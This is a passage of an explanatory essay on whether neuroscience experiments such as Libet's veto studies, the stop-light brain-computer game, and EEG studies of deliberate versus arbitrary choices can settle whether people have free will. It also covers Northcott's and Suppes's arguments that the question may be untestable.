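Even an accurate prediction would leave open whether the person could still change their mind. When the 2008 study came out, Soon's colleague John-Dylan Haynes said in a press release on the science news service idw that the findings did not rule out free will, because nobody yet knew whether people could reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared.

Libet had placed free will in this ability to veto an urge. In 1999 he estimated that a person has about 100 ms to do so. He put the true moment of awareness about 150 ms before the muscle became active, and the motor cortex spends the last 50 ms activating the nerve cells in the spinal cord.

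Libet's team tried to record a veto, but without a movement they had no moment to align the recordings to. So they asked people to prepare to flex when the spot reached a set position on the clock, then cancel the movement 100 to 200 ms before it got there. A drift like an RP built up as usual, then flattened or reversed about 150 to 250 ms before the set time. Libet took this as evidence that people can stop a movement after the brain has begun to prepare it.

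Mele objects that these people never intended to flex. They had agreed in advance to cancel, and a person who knows she won't do something can hardly intend to do it. If Ruth put on her running shoes for a photograph, she would be preparing for a run without intending to run. The trials show that an RP-like drift can occur without a movement, which is a problem for the view that the drift is a decision to move, but they don't show that anybody vetoed a real intention.

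### A race against a computer

A better test would interrupt people who really were about to move, at a moment they could not foresee. Matthias Schultze-Kraft, Haynes and their colleagues did this in 2016 by training a computer to detect each person's readiness potential (RP) as it developed.

The researchers set the experiment up as a game. Ruth sat with a button under her foot and could press it any time after a light turned green. She won points if she pressed while the light was green. If it turned red first, she had to hold still, and she lost points if she pressed anyway. In the first phase, the light turned red at random times, and the researchers used the recordings to train the computer to recognize Ruth's brain activity just before she moved. Later, the computer monitored her EEG and turned the light red when it detected the start of an RP.

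*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review that covers the study, reports that people could cancel a movement even after the RP had started, as long as the light turned red more than about 200 ms before the movement would have begun. The start of the RP was therefore not an irreversible decision. If the light turned red later than that, people could not avoid moving, and the researchers call this limit the point of no return.

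The figure is an average, and according to the review, the point probably varies from one movement to the next. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar note in *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* that Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett, who interrupted people with beeps, had put the point at about 130 ms before the movement. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since people react faster to sounds than to lights, and signals take longer to reach a foot than a finger.

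If Ruth holds still after the red light, nothing proves that she was about to move, and averaging over trials cannot solve this problem. The RP is hard to see on a single trial, so the computer must sometimes have turned on the light when no movement was coming, and the stillness that followed looked like a veto. The evidence for the point of no return is stronger because it comes from movements that people made despite the light. If people could not cancel a movement, many of these movements should have begun well over 200 ms after the light.

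The point of no return can't be compared directly with W, because the experiment measured how late an outside signal can stop a movement, while Libet's veto comes from within the person. The last 200 ms before movement, when people couldn't stop, includes the time needed to see the light and recognise that it is red. In the reaction-time study that Mele cites, people took 231 ms to get from a signal to muscle activity. Somebody who stops because of her own second thoughts doesn't have to wait for a light and might be able to stop later. People might therefore still have time for a veto, even though they reported their intentions on average only 122 ms before moving across the studies in Braun's meta-analysis.

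### Whether the veto has unconscious causes

One objection to Libet's proposal is that if unconscious brain activity starts every voluntary movement, it presumably starts every voluntary veto too. People would then have no more control over stopping a movement than over starting one.

In his 1999 essay, Libet replied that vetoing a wish to move is an act of control, which differs from becoming aware of the wish. He knew of no theory or experiment that required unconscious activity to determine the veto. He allowed that the considerations behind a veto, such as Ruth's belief that the ice is too thin to run on, might develop unconsciously. But he thought a person could consciously decide whether to act on them without unconscious processes determining that decision.

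The reply is consistent, but Libet had no independent evidence for it. He had argued that starting a movement takes several hundred milliseconds of unconscious activity, and he now supposed that stopping one needs none. Reimer notes in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?* that many critics saw this as a form of dualism, in which an immaterial mind intervenes in the brain. But believing in vetoes doesn't require dualism, because the conscious decision to stop could be a brain process with its own causes and still stop the movement.

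*There is no free won't* (2013) describes an experiment on where the decision to stop comes from. Participants received a signal to respond, to hold back, or to choose for themselves. The researchers measured the EEG of 13 participants in three periods of 50 ms just before the signal. In two of the three, the activity was stronger when people later chose a rapid response than when they chose to hold back or delay. Since the activity came before the signal, it could not have been a response to it. The paper concludes that last-moment decisions to inhibit or delay may depend on unconscious preparation.

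The title goes further than that. The finding needs repeating because the study used so few people and such a short window. A difference in average activity also shows at most an influence on the choice. An accumulator model would predict the same result, since Ruth is more likely to go if her activity is near the threshold when the signal comes. Her starting level would affect the outcome without determining it. The experiment does count against the idea that a veto is independent of earlier brain activity.

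People also have limited control over their own preparation. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, participants saw how large their RP had been after each movement and tried to find a way of moving that made it as small as possible. The researchers found no evidence that anyone succeeded. Together with the stop-light game, this suggests that people can cancel a movement but cannot make one without the usual preparation. This limits how they act, but it doesn't obviously limit their freedom. Ruth can still decide whether to run, even though she can't run without raising her heart rate.

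Even if the veto worked as Libet hoped, it would be odd to limit free will to it. Libet thought the veto fitted traditional ethics well, since most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do. But doing the right thing often requires acting. If Ruth sees somebody fall on the path, she has to go over and help, not just avoid doing harm.

### What an early prediction implies

Compatibilists don't think predictability in itself threatens free will. Ruth's husband predicts her Tuesday runs with far better than 60% accuracy because he knows her reasons. A brain recording would be a problem if it predicted what she would do regardless of her reasons. To test that, an experimenter could wait until the decoder predicted the right-hand button and then offer Ruth £10 to press the left one. If she noticed the offer and wanted the money but still pressed the right one, her choice would not be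 responding to her reasons.

Soon's team made no such offer, but the stop-light game comes close. The red light gave people a new reason not to press, because pressing would lose them points, and they could act on that reason after the RP had begun. They could therefore still respond to reasons until about 200 ms before the movement. This is modest evidence for compatibilist free will, although people usually discuss the experiment as a Libet-style test.

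The predictions are too weak to count for much against libertarianism. Most libertarians accept that habits and desires make some choices more likely than others, as long as they don't determine the choice. If Ruth's earlier brain activity made her 60% likely to press left, she could still have pressed right. Lam (2016), in *The Volitional (In)significance of Neuroscience*, notes that the weak accuracy in Soon's study might reflect only such a bias. He thinks such experiments could in principle cast doubt on some libertarian views, though it is disputed whether even perfect prediction would refute them.

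The decoder's mistakes don't support the libertarian view either. A scanner that averages the activity of many thousands of neurons over two seconds would miss most of what determines a choice, even if the choice were completely determined. So 60% accuracy fits the view that choices are fixed in advance about as well as the view that they aren't.

The predictions count most against conscious control, but how much they count depends on who is supposed to be in control. *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008), a post on the blog Practical Ethics, points out that "we" could mean the conscious self, the whole mind, or the whole person, brain and body included. If Ruth is the whole person, activity in her frontopolar cortex is part of how she chooses. If she is only her conscious self, the early signal may be an outside influence on her choice of button, though a slight one at 0.03 bits. Even then,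 she would have consciously agreed to press one of the two buttons, and the researchers had deliberately given her no reason to prefer either.

The stop-light game also doesn't show whether awareness plays a role in stopping. People saw a red light and stopped, but they may have begun to stop before they were aware of seeing it, as a driver can brake before realising why. To test this, researchers would have to compare stop signals that people consciously noticed with equally strong ones that they didn't, and see whether people could still cancel the movement when they hadn't noticed the signal.

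## Choices that matter to the chooser

Nobody deserves praise or blame for flexing a wrist at one moment rather than another. The choices people have in mind when they argue about free will, such as whether to help a friend or take a job, usually have reasons and consequences. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reports the criticism that Libet-style experiments do not test free will at all, because a participant's choice of movement has no consequences.

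Libet studied such movements because he thought that outside factors should not determine a completely free act, and picking a moment to flex meets that condition better than choosing between two jobs with different salaries. But this standard also excludes most choices made for good reasons, and nearly everyone in the debate thinks that responding to reasons is part of free will. The objection would matter less if the brain made arbitrary and reasoned choices in the same way, which researchers can test.

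### A thousand dollars for charity

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared arbitrary and deliberate choices in the same people. They recruited 20 volunteers who were active in their communities and analysed data from 18, excluding one for a poor recording and another for responding very slowly.

If Ruth had taken part, she would first have rated 50 non-profit organisations from 1 to 7 by how much she wanted each to receive $1,000. Some were uncontroversial, like a cancer research institute, and others took sides on guns or abortion. She would then have seen two causes at a time and pressed a key with her left or right index finger. In deliberate blocks, she chose which cause should get $1,000. In arbitrary blocks, each cause would get $500 whichever key she pressed, and the researchers urged her to ignore her preferences. The money was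 real, although a lottery at the end determined which choices counted.

The researchers kept everything else as similar as they could. In both conditions, Ruth would have seen the same kind of screen, kept her fingers on the same keys and pressed as soon as she had decided. Occasional memory questions would have given her a reason to read the causes even in arbitrary blocks. The researchers did not ask for W times, because they distrusted such reports and knew that watching a clock can change the EEG.

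People took 2.33 seconds on average over deliberate choices and 0.99 seconds over arbitrary ones. In deliberate blocks, they picked the cause they had rated higher 99% of the time when the ratings were at least four points apart, and 83% of the time when they were one point apart. They also took longer to choose when the ratings were close. In arbitrary blocks, people picked the higher-rated cause only about half the time, so they had mostly managed to ignore their preferences.

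The readiness potential appeared as usual before arbitrary choices, but before deliberate ones it was too weak to distinguish from zero. Over the last second, the voltage fell about seven times as steeply before arbitrary choices as before deliberate ones. The downward slope was statistically significant in 14 of the 18 people for arbitrary choices and in 5 for deliberate ones. The lateralised readiness potential, which indicates which hand is about to move, was about the same in both conditions. The brain therefore prepared the hand before deliberate choices too, but with little or none of the usual slow drift.

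### Absent or only weak

Whether the RP was absent or just weak depends partly on the baseline, the stretch of recording that researchers treat as zero. With a baseline from before the causes appeared, the data were inconclusive. With a baseline from 1 to 0.5 seconds before the key press, the data were about three times as likely if deliberate choices had no RP as if they had one. One reviewer, whose report eLife published with Maoz and colleagues' paper, objected that the later baseline would subtract any drift that had started early and built up slowly. To that reviewer, the curves looked like RPs of very different sizes in the two conditions.

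The team addressed some of the other objections. A reviewer suspected that a filter for removing slow electrical drifts had also removed part of the RP, but a gentler filter gave the same result in an analysis of 14 people. The team also compared each person's faster deliberate choices (1.63 seconds on average) with their slower arbitrary ones (1.40 seconds), and the difference in the RP remained.

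People may have prepared earlier in arbitrary blocks, and this is harder to rule out. Ruth would have known which kind of block she was in, so in an arbitrary block she could have settled on the left key before the causes appeared, whereas in a deliberate block she had to read them first. Another signal may also have hidden the RP. While people make up their minds, a positive voltage builds up towards the back of the head and peaks when they respond, and it could partly cancel a negative drift nearby. It is therefore safer to describe the RP in deliberate blocks as "much weaker" than as "absent".

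### Two races in the brain

Maoz's team explained their result by extending the accumulator model, in which a noisy signal triggers a movement when it crosses a threshold. In their version, one brain area accumulates the value of the options, and another, under the electrode that picks up the RP, accumulates mainly noise. Each area has two accumulators, one for each option, which race to a threshold.

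In a deliberate choice, only the race over value decides the outcome. Activity in the noisy area is at a random level when that race ends, so averaging it across trials gives only a faint slope. In an arbitrary choice, only the noisy race decides the outcome, so averaging produces a readiness potential, as in Schurger's model.

The team chose most of the model's settings to match people's response times and choices. They used the EEG only to set the ratio between the pushes in the two areas during deliberate choices. For an easy deliberate choice, the steady push was 0.23 towards the preferred cause and 0.06 towards the other. Given the model's leak and its threshold of 0.3, a push must exceed about 0.16 to reach the threshold without noise, so only the push towards the preferred cause could do so. For an easy arbitrary choice, the pushes were 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise was nearly three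 times as large. Either push would eventually reach the threshold without noise, but noise usually makes one of them reach it sooner and largely determines which.

Even in this model, an arbitrary choice does not come from noise alone, because the steady push ensures that Ruth will press something. A reviewer of an earlier version objected that activity with a steady push behind it is not just noise. The model also cannot confirm that the RP comes from noise, because its faint slope before deliberate choices follows from the researchers' own assumption that the noisy area has no threshold in those trials.

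### What a missing RP would show

If people can move voluntarily with little or no RP, then not every voluntary action requires one. That weakens the fifth premise of the argument from Libet's results, that other actions start in the same way as a spontaneous flex of the wrist. A sceptic who wants to apply Libet's findings to Ruth's choice of charity would need evidence from choices like hers.

Her choice could still have begun unconsciously. Maoz's team acknowledge having no positive evidence that consciousness plays a larger part in deliberate choices. They also expect other brain activity to precede such choices, since denying this would imply dualism. Some of that activity could be unconscious, and an electrode on the top of the head could easily miss it.

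The absence of a readiness potential would not support libertarian free will either. In the model, deliberate choices contain less noise than arbitrary ones, so a person's values come closer to determining the outcome.

### Experiments that found an RP

Six years later, a team that included Maoz got a different result. In *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025), 50 people squeezed a grip in their left or right hand to choose between two options that added virtual paint to coloured buckets. Full buckets earned them money in some blocks and nothing in others. The researchers expected the RP before rewarded choices to be no stronger than before unrewarded ones, but it was somewhat stronger.

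The evidence for this is modest. The data on the RP's slope were about twice as likely if easy rewarded choices differed from arbitrary ones as if they did not, and about three times as likely for hard rewarded choices. But slower responses cannot explain the difference between easy rewarded choices and arbitrary ones, as they might in the donation task, because the two took almost the same time (2.37 and 2.32 seconds).

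The reward might explain the larger RP, since Pech and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the RP was larger when an arbitrary action earned a reward. Participants also squeezed slightly harder when money was at stake, and other research had linked greater effort to a larger RP. Deliberation seems to have made little difference to the RP, which was similar before hard and easy rewarded choices even though participants said they had deliberated much more over the hard ones.

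Pech's team also describe three earlier comparisons, by Verbaarschot, Nann and Blignaut and their colleagues.

| Experiment | People taking part | The choice that mattered | RP compared with the less important choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maoz and colleagues, 2019 | 20 | Which cause should get $1,000 | Absent or much weaker |
| Verbaarschot and colleagues, 2019 | 41 | Actions in a game to save a cartoon whale | No significant difference |
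| Nann and colleagues, 2019 | 2 | A bungee jump of 192 metres instead of a 1-metre jump | No significant difference |
| Blignaut and colleague, 2022 | 29 | Moral judgements that people believed real courts would use | No significant difference |
| Pech and colleagues, 2025 | 50 | Which option would earn more money | Somewhat stronger |

The three null results are weak evidence, because the studies were small and their statistical methods could not show that the RPs were the same. The other two results conflict, and Pech's team suggest several reasons why. Their participants earned money for themselves instead of giving it away, and compared quantities instead of charitable causes. They also had to wait at least a second before squeezing, whereas the donors pressed as soon as they had decided. If Ruth had already chosen a grip by the end of that second, she only had to pick when to squeeze,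 much as in Libet's task. This could explain the RP before rewarded choices, but not why it was stronger.

Fong and colleagues cite two further studies for the claim that the RP is larger before deliberate actions than arbitrary ones, but neither appears to have tested choices that mattered more. In one, by Masaki and colleagues, people had to produce a target amount of force. In the other, *The Readiness Potential reflects expectation, not uncertainty, in the timing of action* (Travers, Friedemann and Haggard, 2020), people learned the best time to act by trial and error. The RP grew as they learned, which suggests that it reflects knowing when one is about to move.

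That finding suggests another explanation for the donation result. Someone weighing two charities can't easily foresee when she will make up her mind, but someone who is just going to press a key can foresee when she will press it. The RP may have been weak before deliberate choices because people couldn't easily anticipate when they would decide, rather than because reasons had replaced noise. Nobody has tested this in the donation task.

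The claim that deliberate choices lack an RP is therefore doubtful. But the studies don't support the assumption that findings about arbitrary choices apply unchanged to deliberate ones. Even if an RP does precede a rewarded choice, Libet would still have to show that the RP begins with a decision for his argument to work.

### Choosing a balloon

Fong's own experiment tested whether the brain forms a free choice differently from a forced one. The researchers recorded EEG from 49 adults during a task framed as collecting colourful balloons for a rainbow-themed party. When a balloon had two colours, participants could choose either, and when it had one, they had to choose that colour. They pressed a key with the right middle finger as soon as they had decided, and only afterwards indicated which colour they had chosen. The first press was the same movement every time, so differences between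 fingers or hands could not affect the comparison.

The researchers examined three signals before that press:

- the centro-parietal positivity, the positive voltage towards the back of the head that builds up as people reach a decision
- brain rhythms of 8 to 30 cycles per second over the left motor cortex, which weaken as the right hand gets ready to move
- a readiness potential over the left motor cortex.

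A signal that accumulates towards a threshold should change faster before quick decisions than before slow ones, but reach the same level just before the press. The positivity and the rhythms broadly followed this pattern for both free and forced choices. The evidence that the readiness potential did so was weaker, and Fong's team think this potential may reflect only the last stage of preparing the hand.

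None of the three signals differed reliably between free and forced choices just before the press. The rhythms differed earlier, from 740 to 460 ms before the press, which the researchers attribute to free choices taking longer (1.10 seconds, compared with 0.86 for forced ones). The experiment could have missed small differences.

If the brain handles a free choice in the same way as a forced one, it does not follow that the freedom is an illusion. In BBC Science Focus' *How the experiment that nearly killed free will is still haunting neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues on similar grounds about choices in general. He says that a decision to move to London comes from the same deterministic circuitry as pulling a hand away from a hot stove. His argument depends on the circuitry being deterministic, not on its being shared. If every brain process is determined, both decisions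 are determined even if they have no circuitry in common. If some processes are not determined, the shared circuitry may be among them.

A shared mechanism also reveals little about where a choice comes from. Officials can count votes the same way after a fair election and after one in which thugs threatened the voters, so someone who watched only the count could not tell the two apart. In Fong's experiment, the colour on the screen settled a forced choice, whereas a free one also depended on the participant's preferences and plans for the party. The height of an EEG signal just before the press does not show whether those preferences made a difference, which is the compatibilist's question, or whether everything that went into the choice determined the result, which is the libertarian's.

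A difference between the signals would not have shown that the free choices were free, either. The brain responds differently to music and speech, but neither response is freer.

Fong's results fit a proposal by Marcel Brass, Ariel Furstenberg and Alfred Mele that one accumulation process underlies both arbitrary and deliberate choices, with noise dominating when there is little reason to prefer either option, and preferences and goals dominating otherwise. Maoz's model has a separate process for each kind of choice. The balloon task doesn't distinguish between these views, because it compared free choices with forced ones rather than important choices with trivial ones. Also, the usual RP at the top of the head was not apparent in either condition after Fong's team processed the recordings to separate overlapping signals. The experiment therefore doesn't resolve the conflict between Maoz's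 and Pech's results.

### The price of importance

Choosing a colour for an imaginary party matters little more than flexing a finger. Researchers could make the choices more important, but EEG studies usually need many recordings of each kind of choice, and repeating a choice makes it matter less.

In the donation task, each person made 360 choices, and the lottery selected one of them for a $20 donation. One of the 20 participants' selected choices was then drawn for a further $1,000 donation. If every choice had an equal chance, each deliberate choice had a 1 in 360 chance of directing $20 and a 1 in 7,200 chance of directing another $1,000. A "$1,000 decision" therefore directed about 19 cents on average.

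One remedy would be to have each person make a single choice with the full amount at stake, and average across people. The 18 participants provided about 2,500 usable recordings of deliberate choices, so collecting as many from single decisions would take 2,500 people and $2.5 million. The bungee experiment had a more frightening choice but only two participants.

Important choices are also hard to time. When Ruth decides to flex her wrist, her muscle contracts, and the researchers can align their recordings to that moment. If she decides over several months to change careers, she may sign the contract long after making up her mind, and there may be no single moment when she decided.

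Her past also has more influence when a choice matters. In the donation task, ratings people gave before the main experiment predicted their easy deliberate choices with 99% accuracy, compared with the 60% that Soon's team achieved with a brain scanner. Such predictability doesn't trouble compatibilists, but it means that recordings from the last two seconds may miss most of what produced the choice. If Ruth has cared about child protection since she was a teenager, the researchers will see her apply that preference but not form it. An experiment on a momentary intention also couldn't capture the process described in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, which draws on the Stoics to argue that people become free slowly, by developing their character through constant effort.

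Researchers could try to resolve the conflict over the readiness potential (RP) by varying the reward and the need to deliberate separately, while keeping the force and timing of the response the same. Khalighinejad and colleagues have already matched how often and when people moved when they compared self-chosen and instructed decisions to skip a wait. If skipping also cost a charity money, participants would have another reason to weigh. The study would need enough people to provide evidence for either a difference between conditions or the absence of one, and an analysis that separates the RP from the nearby positive signal.

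A more informative experiment would give Ruth a reason to switch, as the offer of £10 to press the other button does, but in a choice that mattered to her, such as which charity to support. Once her brain activity began to favour one charity, the researchers would tell her truthfully that that charity had wasted most of last year's donations, and see whether she switched.

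## The argument that no feasible experiment can decide

Telling Ruth that her favourite charity had wasted its donations would test whether she responds to reasons, but not whether earlier events had already fixed her response, which is what a libertarian wants to know. The philosopher Robert Northcott argues in *Free will is not a testable hypothesis* that no foreseeable experiment could settle that second question.

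Northcott takes free will to be a capacity to influence the world independently of prior physical causes, with a kind of control that distinguishes free choices from random ones. He allows that such a capacity might exist, though some philosophers dismiss the idea as unintelligible before looking at any evidence. He then asks what neuroscientists would have to find to show that people have it or lack it. Only outside evidence counts here, not what Ruth knows from the inside.

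### Proving that nothing fixed the choice

Suppose Ruth decides to raise her hand, and events in her brain send impulses down the nerves to her arm. To verify that she acted freely, researchers would have to show that nothing earlier fully determined those brain events. She could still have acted freely if earlier activity only made them more likely, because that would leave something for her to settle.

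Researchers have not found a complete set of prior causes for most decisions, but that proves very little, because scientists often fail to explain something and then find the explanation later. To prove more, researchers would have to show that no complete physical cause exists.

Scientists can sometimes prove that a cause is absent. They have established that nothing outside a radioactive atom makes it decay, and that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Northcott points out that in these cases researchers could remove the suspected cause, by sealing the atom in a box or by comparing children who had the vaccine with children who hadn't. But nobody can isolate a living brain while it makes a decision, or recruit a control group with no neural activity. Brain activity always precedes a decision, and the question is whether it fixed the decision completely or only in part.

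Statistics can't settle that either. A researcher might find that earlier brain activity accounts for 70% of the variation in people's choices, but the other 30% is only variation nobody has explained yet. Northcott thinks that verification would require fully explaining every physical event in the brain at the level of neurons. He leaves open whether people will ever be able to do that.

### Predicting every choice

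To falsify free will, researchers would have to show that prior physical causes fix people's choices. The best evidence would be perfect neuroprediction, meaning a decoder that never wrongly predicted a choice from brain activity. If a decoder is wrong about one in ten of Ruth's choices, the cause may be noise in her brain or a poor scanner, but a libertarian can say that she exercised her free will on those occasions.

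Even perfect prediction might not disprove free will. Northcott imagines a society whose members always do their duty. An observer who knew their duties could predict everything they did, yet they might choose it freely every time. So it matters what a prediction is based on. In the donation experiment, people's own ratings predicted their easy choices 99% of the time, which doesn't threaten anyone's free will. Northcott sets this worry aside because it would only make free will harder to falsify, and argues that perfect neuroprediction is probably impossible.

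His first reason is that successful models of complex systems usually involve chance. Neuroscientists use probabilities to describe the firing of a neuron, and Northcott sees no trend towards deterministic models. The mouse recordings that revealed a steady push towards action are a small exception, but noise still affected the timing. His second reason is that the brain may be chaotic, like the billiard table with a curved obstacle, in which case nobody could measure it precisely enough to predict every choice.

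A perfect record would also have to be very long. If a decoder predicted 1,000 choices in a row correctly, its long-run error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. One choice in every few hundred could therefore still be free.

If perfect prediction of choices proved impossible, that would show only that the researchers' models are incomplete or involve chance. The causes they left out could still be physical, so the failure would not establish that free will exists.

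### Why 80% accuracy changes few minds

Evidence can change people's minds without proving anything, so an imperfect decoder might still matter. Northcott replies that even 80% or 90% accuracy would hardly affect the debate. A calculation with made-up numbers shows why.

Suppose a believer is 90% confident that people have libertarian free will, a sceptic is only 10% confident, and a new decoder predicts people's choices with 80% accuracy. This result would not be surprising without free will, because a crude scanner would miss many of the causes of a choice. It would not be very surprising with free will either, because most libertarians accept that habits and desires influence choices. We can assume that the probability of such a result is 30% without free will and 20% with it.

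To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each person's starting odds by the ratio of these two probabilities. The believer's odds in favour of free will were 9 to 1. Multiplying by 20/30 makes them 6 to 1, or 86% confidence. The table also shows how 99% accuracy would change each person's confidence if that result had a probability of 10% without free will and 0.1% with it.

| Decoder's accuracy | Believer's confidence in free will | Sceptic's confidence in free will |
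|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 86% | 7% |
| 99% | 8% | 0.1% |

The 99% decoder would change the believer's mind only if the believer accepts that the probability of such a result, given free will, is 0.1%. Some libertarians think that a person's settled character fixes most everyday choices and that free will operates only occasionally. They might put that probability at 5%, and their confidence in free will would then fall only to 82%.

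Northcott argues that the force of a test depends on background assumptions. If Ruth's watch records that she ran ten kilometres in twenty minutes, she will conclude that the watch is faulty, because she is far surer of her own limits than of the watch. An experiment can settle a dispute only if both sides share enough background assumptions. In the free will debate, each side thinks the other has the burden of proof, so each can keep its view when the evidence is inconclusive. This disagreement about the burden of proof rests on others that experiments can't settle either, such as whether everything has a natural explanation.

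This makes testability depend partly on how stubborn people are. By the same standard, flat-earthers who were stubborn enough could make the shape of the Earth untestable. Northcott accepts that testability is relative to what the two sides believe, but his conclusion is interesting only if both sides are reasonable. It is plausible that they are when the best decoders are right 60% or 80% of the time. It would be less plausible if decoders reached 99% on difficult choices and believers in free will still didn't change their minds.

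Compatibilist free will is different, because an observer can often find out whether somebody acted under coercion. But Northcott argues that we would first have to know whether compatibilism is correct, and no experiment can tell us that. So he thinks the question of whether people have free will remains untestable overall. The philosopher Mark Balaguer, in *A dialogue on Free Will*, thinks the dispute over compatibilism has had too central a role and is largely irrelevant. Researchers can ask whether Ruth responds to reasons, and separately whether anything fixed her choice, without first agreeing on which of these to call "free will".

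### Coin tosses from a rule without chance

The obstacles Northcott describes are practical, and better instruments might reduce them. Suppes (1993) raises a deeper problem in *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*. For some processes, a deterministic model and a model based on chance fit the observations equally well, no matter how many we make.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. We double a number *x* that is at least 0 and less than 1, subtract 1 if the result is 1 or more, and repeat with each new number. Mathematicians write this rule as *x* → 2*x* mod 1. The starting number fixes all the later ones, so the rule involves no chance. For example, 0.3 leads to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6 again.

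Suppose an observer can see only whether each number is below one half, and writes "heads" if it is and "tails" if it isn't. The sequence above becomes heads, tails, heads, heads, tails, tails.

Suppose somebody picks the starting number at random, with every part of the range equally likely. The first record has a probability of one half of being heads. If the first three records are heads, tails, heads, the starting number must be between 0.25 and 0.375. The fourth record will be heads if the starting number was below 0.3125, and tails otherwise. Since 0.3125 is halfway between 0.25 and 0.375, the chances are even, and the first three records don't help predict the fourth.

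After *n* records, the observer has narrowed the starting number down to a range of width 1/2ⁿ, and the next record splits that range in half. Every sequence of *n* heads and tails therefore has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, as it would with *n* tosses of a fair coin, so no statistical test could distinguish the records from coin tosses.

The apparent randomness comes from the starting number, which can be written in binary as a string of 0s and 1s after the point. Doubling the number moves every digit one place to the left, and subtracting 1 removes any 1 that has crossed the point, so each record reveals the next digit of the starting number. A randomly chosen number has random digits, so the records appear random even though the rule adds no randomness.

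A more precise observer can still use a chance model. Suppose she can see which eighth of the range the number is in. If it is in the lowest eighth, doubling takes it to the lowest or second-lowest eighth with equal probability. Each of the other eighths also leads to one of two eighths with equal probability. This is a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state.

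Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, proved that many deterministic systems look like chance processes to anyone who observes them with limited precision. Some deterministic systems that scientists use can be matched at every level of precision by a Markov process. Conversely, every chance process has a deterministic counterpart that gives the same predictions. Werndl (2011), in *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions*, concludes that scientists cannot use differences in observed probabilities to decide which kind of model to prefer.

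Suppes relied on a theorem by the mathematician Donald Ornstein, which covers the billiard ball and its curved obstacle. Physicists can treat the ball's path as deterministic or as partly random, and no observations can decide between the two. Suppes inferred that people can accept or reject determinism without fear of refutation. But nobody has shown that the theorem applies to human decisions. Suppes only conjectured that something similar is true of most physical processes above a certain level of complexity.

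### Choosing between models that fit equally well

The observer who can see eighths knows the first three binary digits of the current number, so she knows the next two "tosses" in advance. If the observer who can see only halves claimed that nothing settled a toss until it happened, she could prove him wrong.

Werndl's handbook chapter *Determinism and Indeterminism* uses this kind of reasoning against Suppes. Scientists who could always make finer observations should prefer the deterministic model if they always found more detail, and the chance model if they found that there was no more. So the evidence could in principle decide between the models if there were no limit on precision.

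In practice there is a limit, but scientists can also use indirect evidence. Galileo's law of falling bodies is about objects on Earth, yet observations of the planets support it indirectly, because Newton's theory explains both. A rival law that fitted the same falling objects but did not follow from Newton's theory would lack that support, so physicists would have good reason to prefer Galileo's. Werndl argues that deterministic models derived from Newton's theory have the same advantage over chance models that merely match their predictions.

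This could work for the brain too. If a well-tested theory of neurons implied a deterministic equation for decisions, it would be reasonable to prefer that equation to a chance model that fitted the same recordings. But at present the standard models of neurons include chance. That is weak evidence of real indeterminism, because the chance may only stand in for details the modellers left out.

Simplicity can also count against a model. One can build a deterministic counterpart to a chance process by putting the whole future sequence into the model's starting state. This is like explaining next week's lottery numbers by saying that the universe was already in a state that would produce them. The model fits perfectly but has no independent support. Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, reports that Werndl calls this kind of model a "cheat".

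Nolland's conclusion is more radical. He thinks that where deterministic and chance models agree about everything scientists have measured, we should mainly believe in what the models share, such as the probabilities of the possible histories. The difference between determinism and indeterminism might exist only in the models, in which case libertarians and hard determinists are arguing about a distinction that doesn't exist in nature.

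The equivalence results therefore show that observations alone may not settle whether choices are determined. Scientists rarely choose between theories on observations alone, so this limit is less serious than it sounds. They also consider theory and simplicity, but these only give reasons to prefer one model, and they may not persuade somebody who already believes that people are an exception to the usual laws.

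### Telling agency from chance

Even if physicists showed that nothing had fixed some of Ruth's decisions, a libertarian would still have to show that *she* had settled them, and that they had not just happened in her brain. On agent-causal theories, Ruth herself causes a free decision, and nothing causes her to cause it.

Two philosophers who developed such theories concede that observation could not confirm them. Northcott quotes Timothy O'Connor as saying that an event caused in this way would be indistinguishable from an essentially random one. Randolph Clarke writes that no observation could reveal whether an indeterministic world contains agent causation.

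Pereboom thinks the evidence already counts against these theories. Suppose physical laws give a 30% probability to the brain events that would lead Ruth to choose coffee. Over 1,000 such choices, we should expect about 300 coffees, and very rarely fewer than 250 or more than 350. If Ruth is a separate cause, free to choose coffee as often as she likes, it would be a strange coincidence if her total fell within that range. It would be far stranger if everybody's choices matched the physical probabilities. Yet nobody has observed people's choices departing from physical laws.

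But the match is a coincidence only if we have reason to expect free choices to follow a different pattern. Perhaps the 30% reflects how strongly Ruth's reasons favour coffee, and she chooses freely in light of those reasons. Northcott thinks that the argument depends on this point, and that defenders of agent causation are not clearly irrational to resist the argument. The observational part of Pereboom's case is also limited, because no physicist has calculated the probability of a human decision from physical laws, so nobody has been able to check whether decisions match it.

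A few physicists have accepted that free will would disturb the physical probabilities and have proposed looking for the disturbance. In quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives the probability of each possible result of a measurement. Nayakar, Omkar and Srikanth (2012), in *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism*, suggest that free will shifts these probabilities towards what the person understands to be best:

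P′ = σPᵁ + (1 − σ)P

Here P is the set of probabilities that the person's physical nature would produce, and Pᵁ is the set that her understanding recommends. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of her free will. If Ruth's physical nature would produce probabilities of 25% for coffee, 25% for tea and 50% for alcohol, while her understanding recommends coffee and tea equally, then a σ of one half reduces the probability of alcohol to 25%. If σ is zero, the Born rule holds exactly.

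A change from 50% to 25% would be easy to detect if anybody knew the original probabilities, but nobody does. Nayakar and colleagues acknowledge that the departures would be hard to distinguish from noise in the brain. They are also not sure where to look, and suggest the pineal gland as a working hypothesis, partly because it is near the centre of the brain. Even a confirmed departure would show only that the expected probabilities were wrong, and a further argument would be needed to show that Ruth was the cause.

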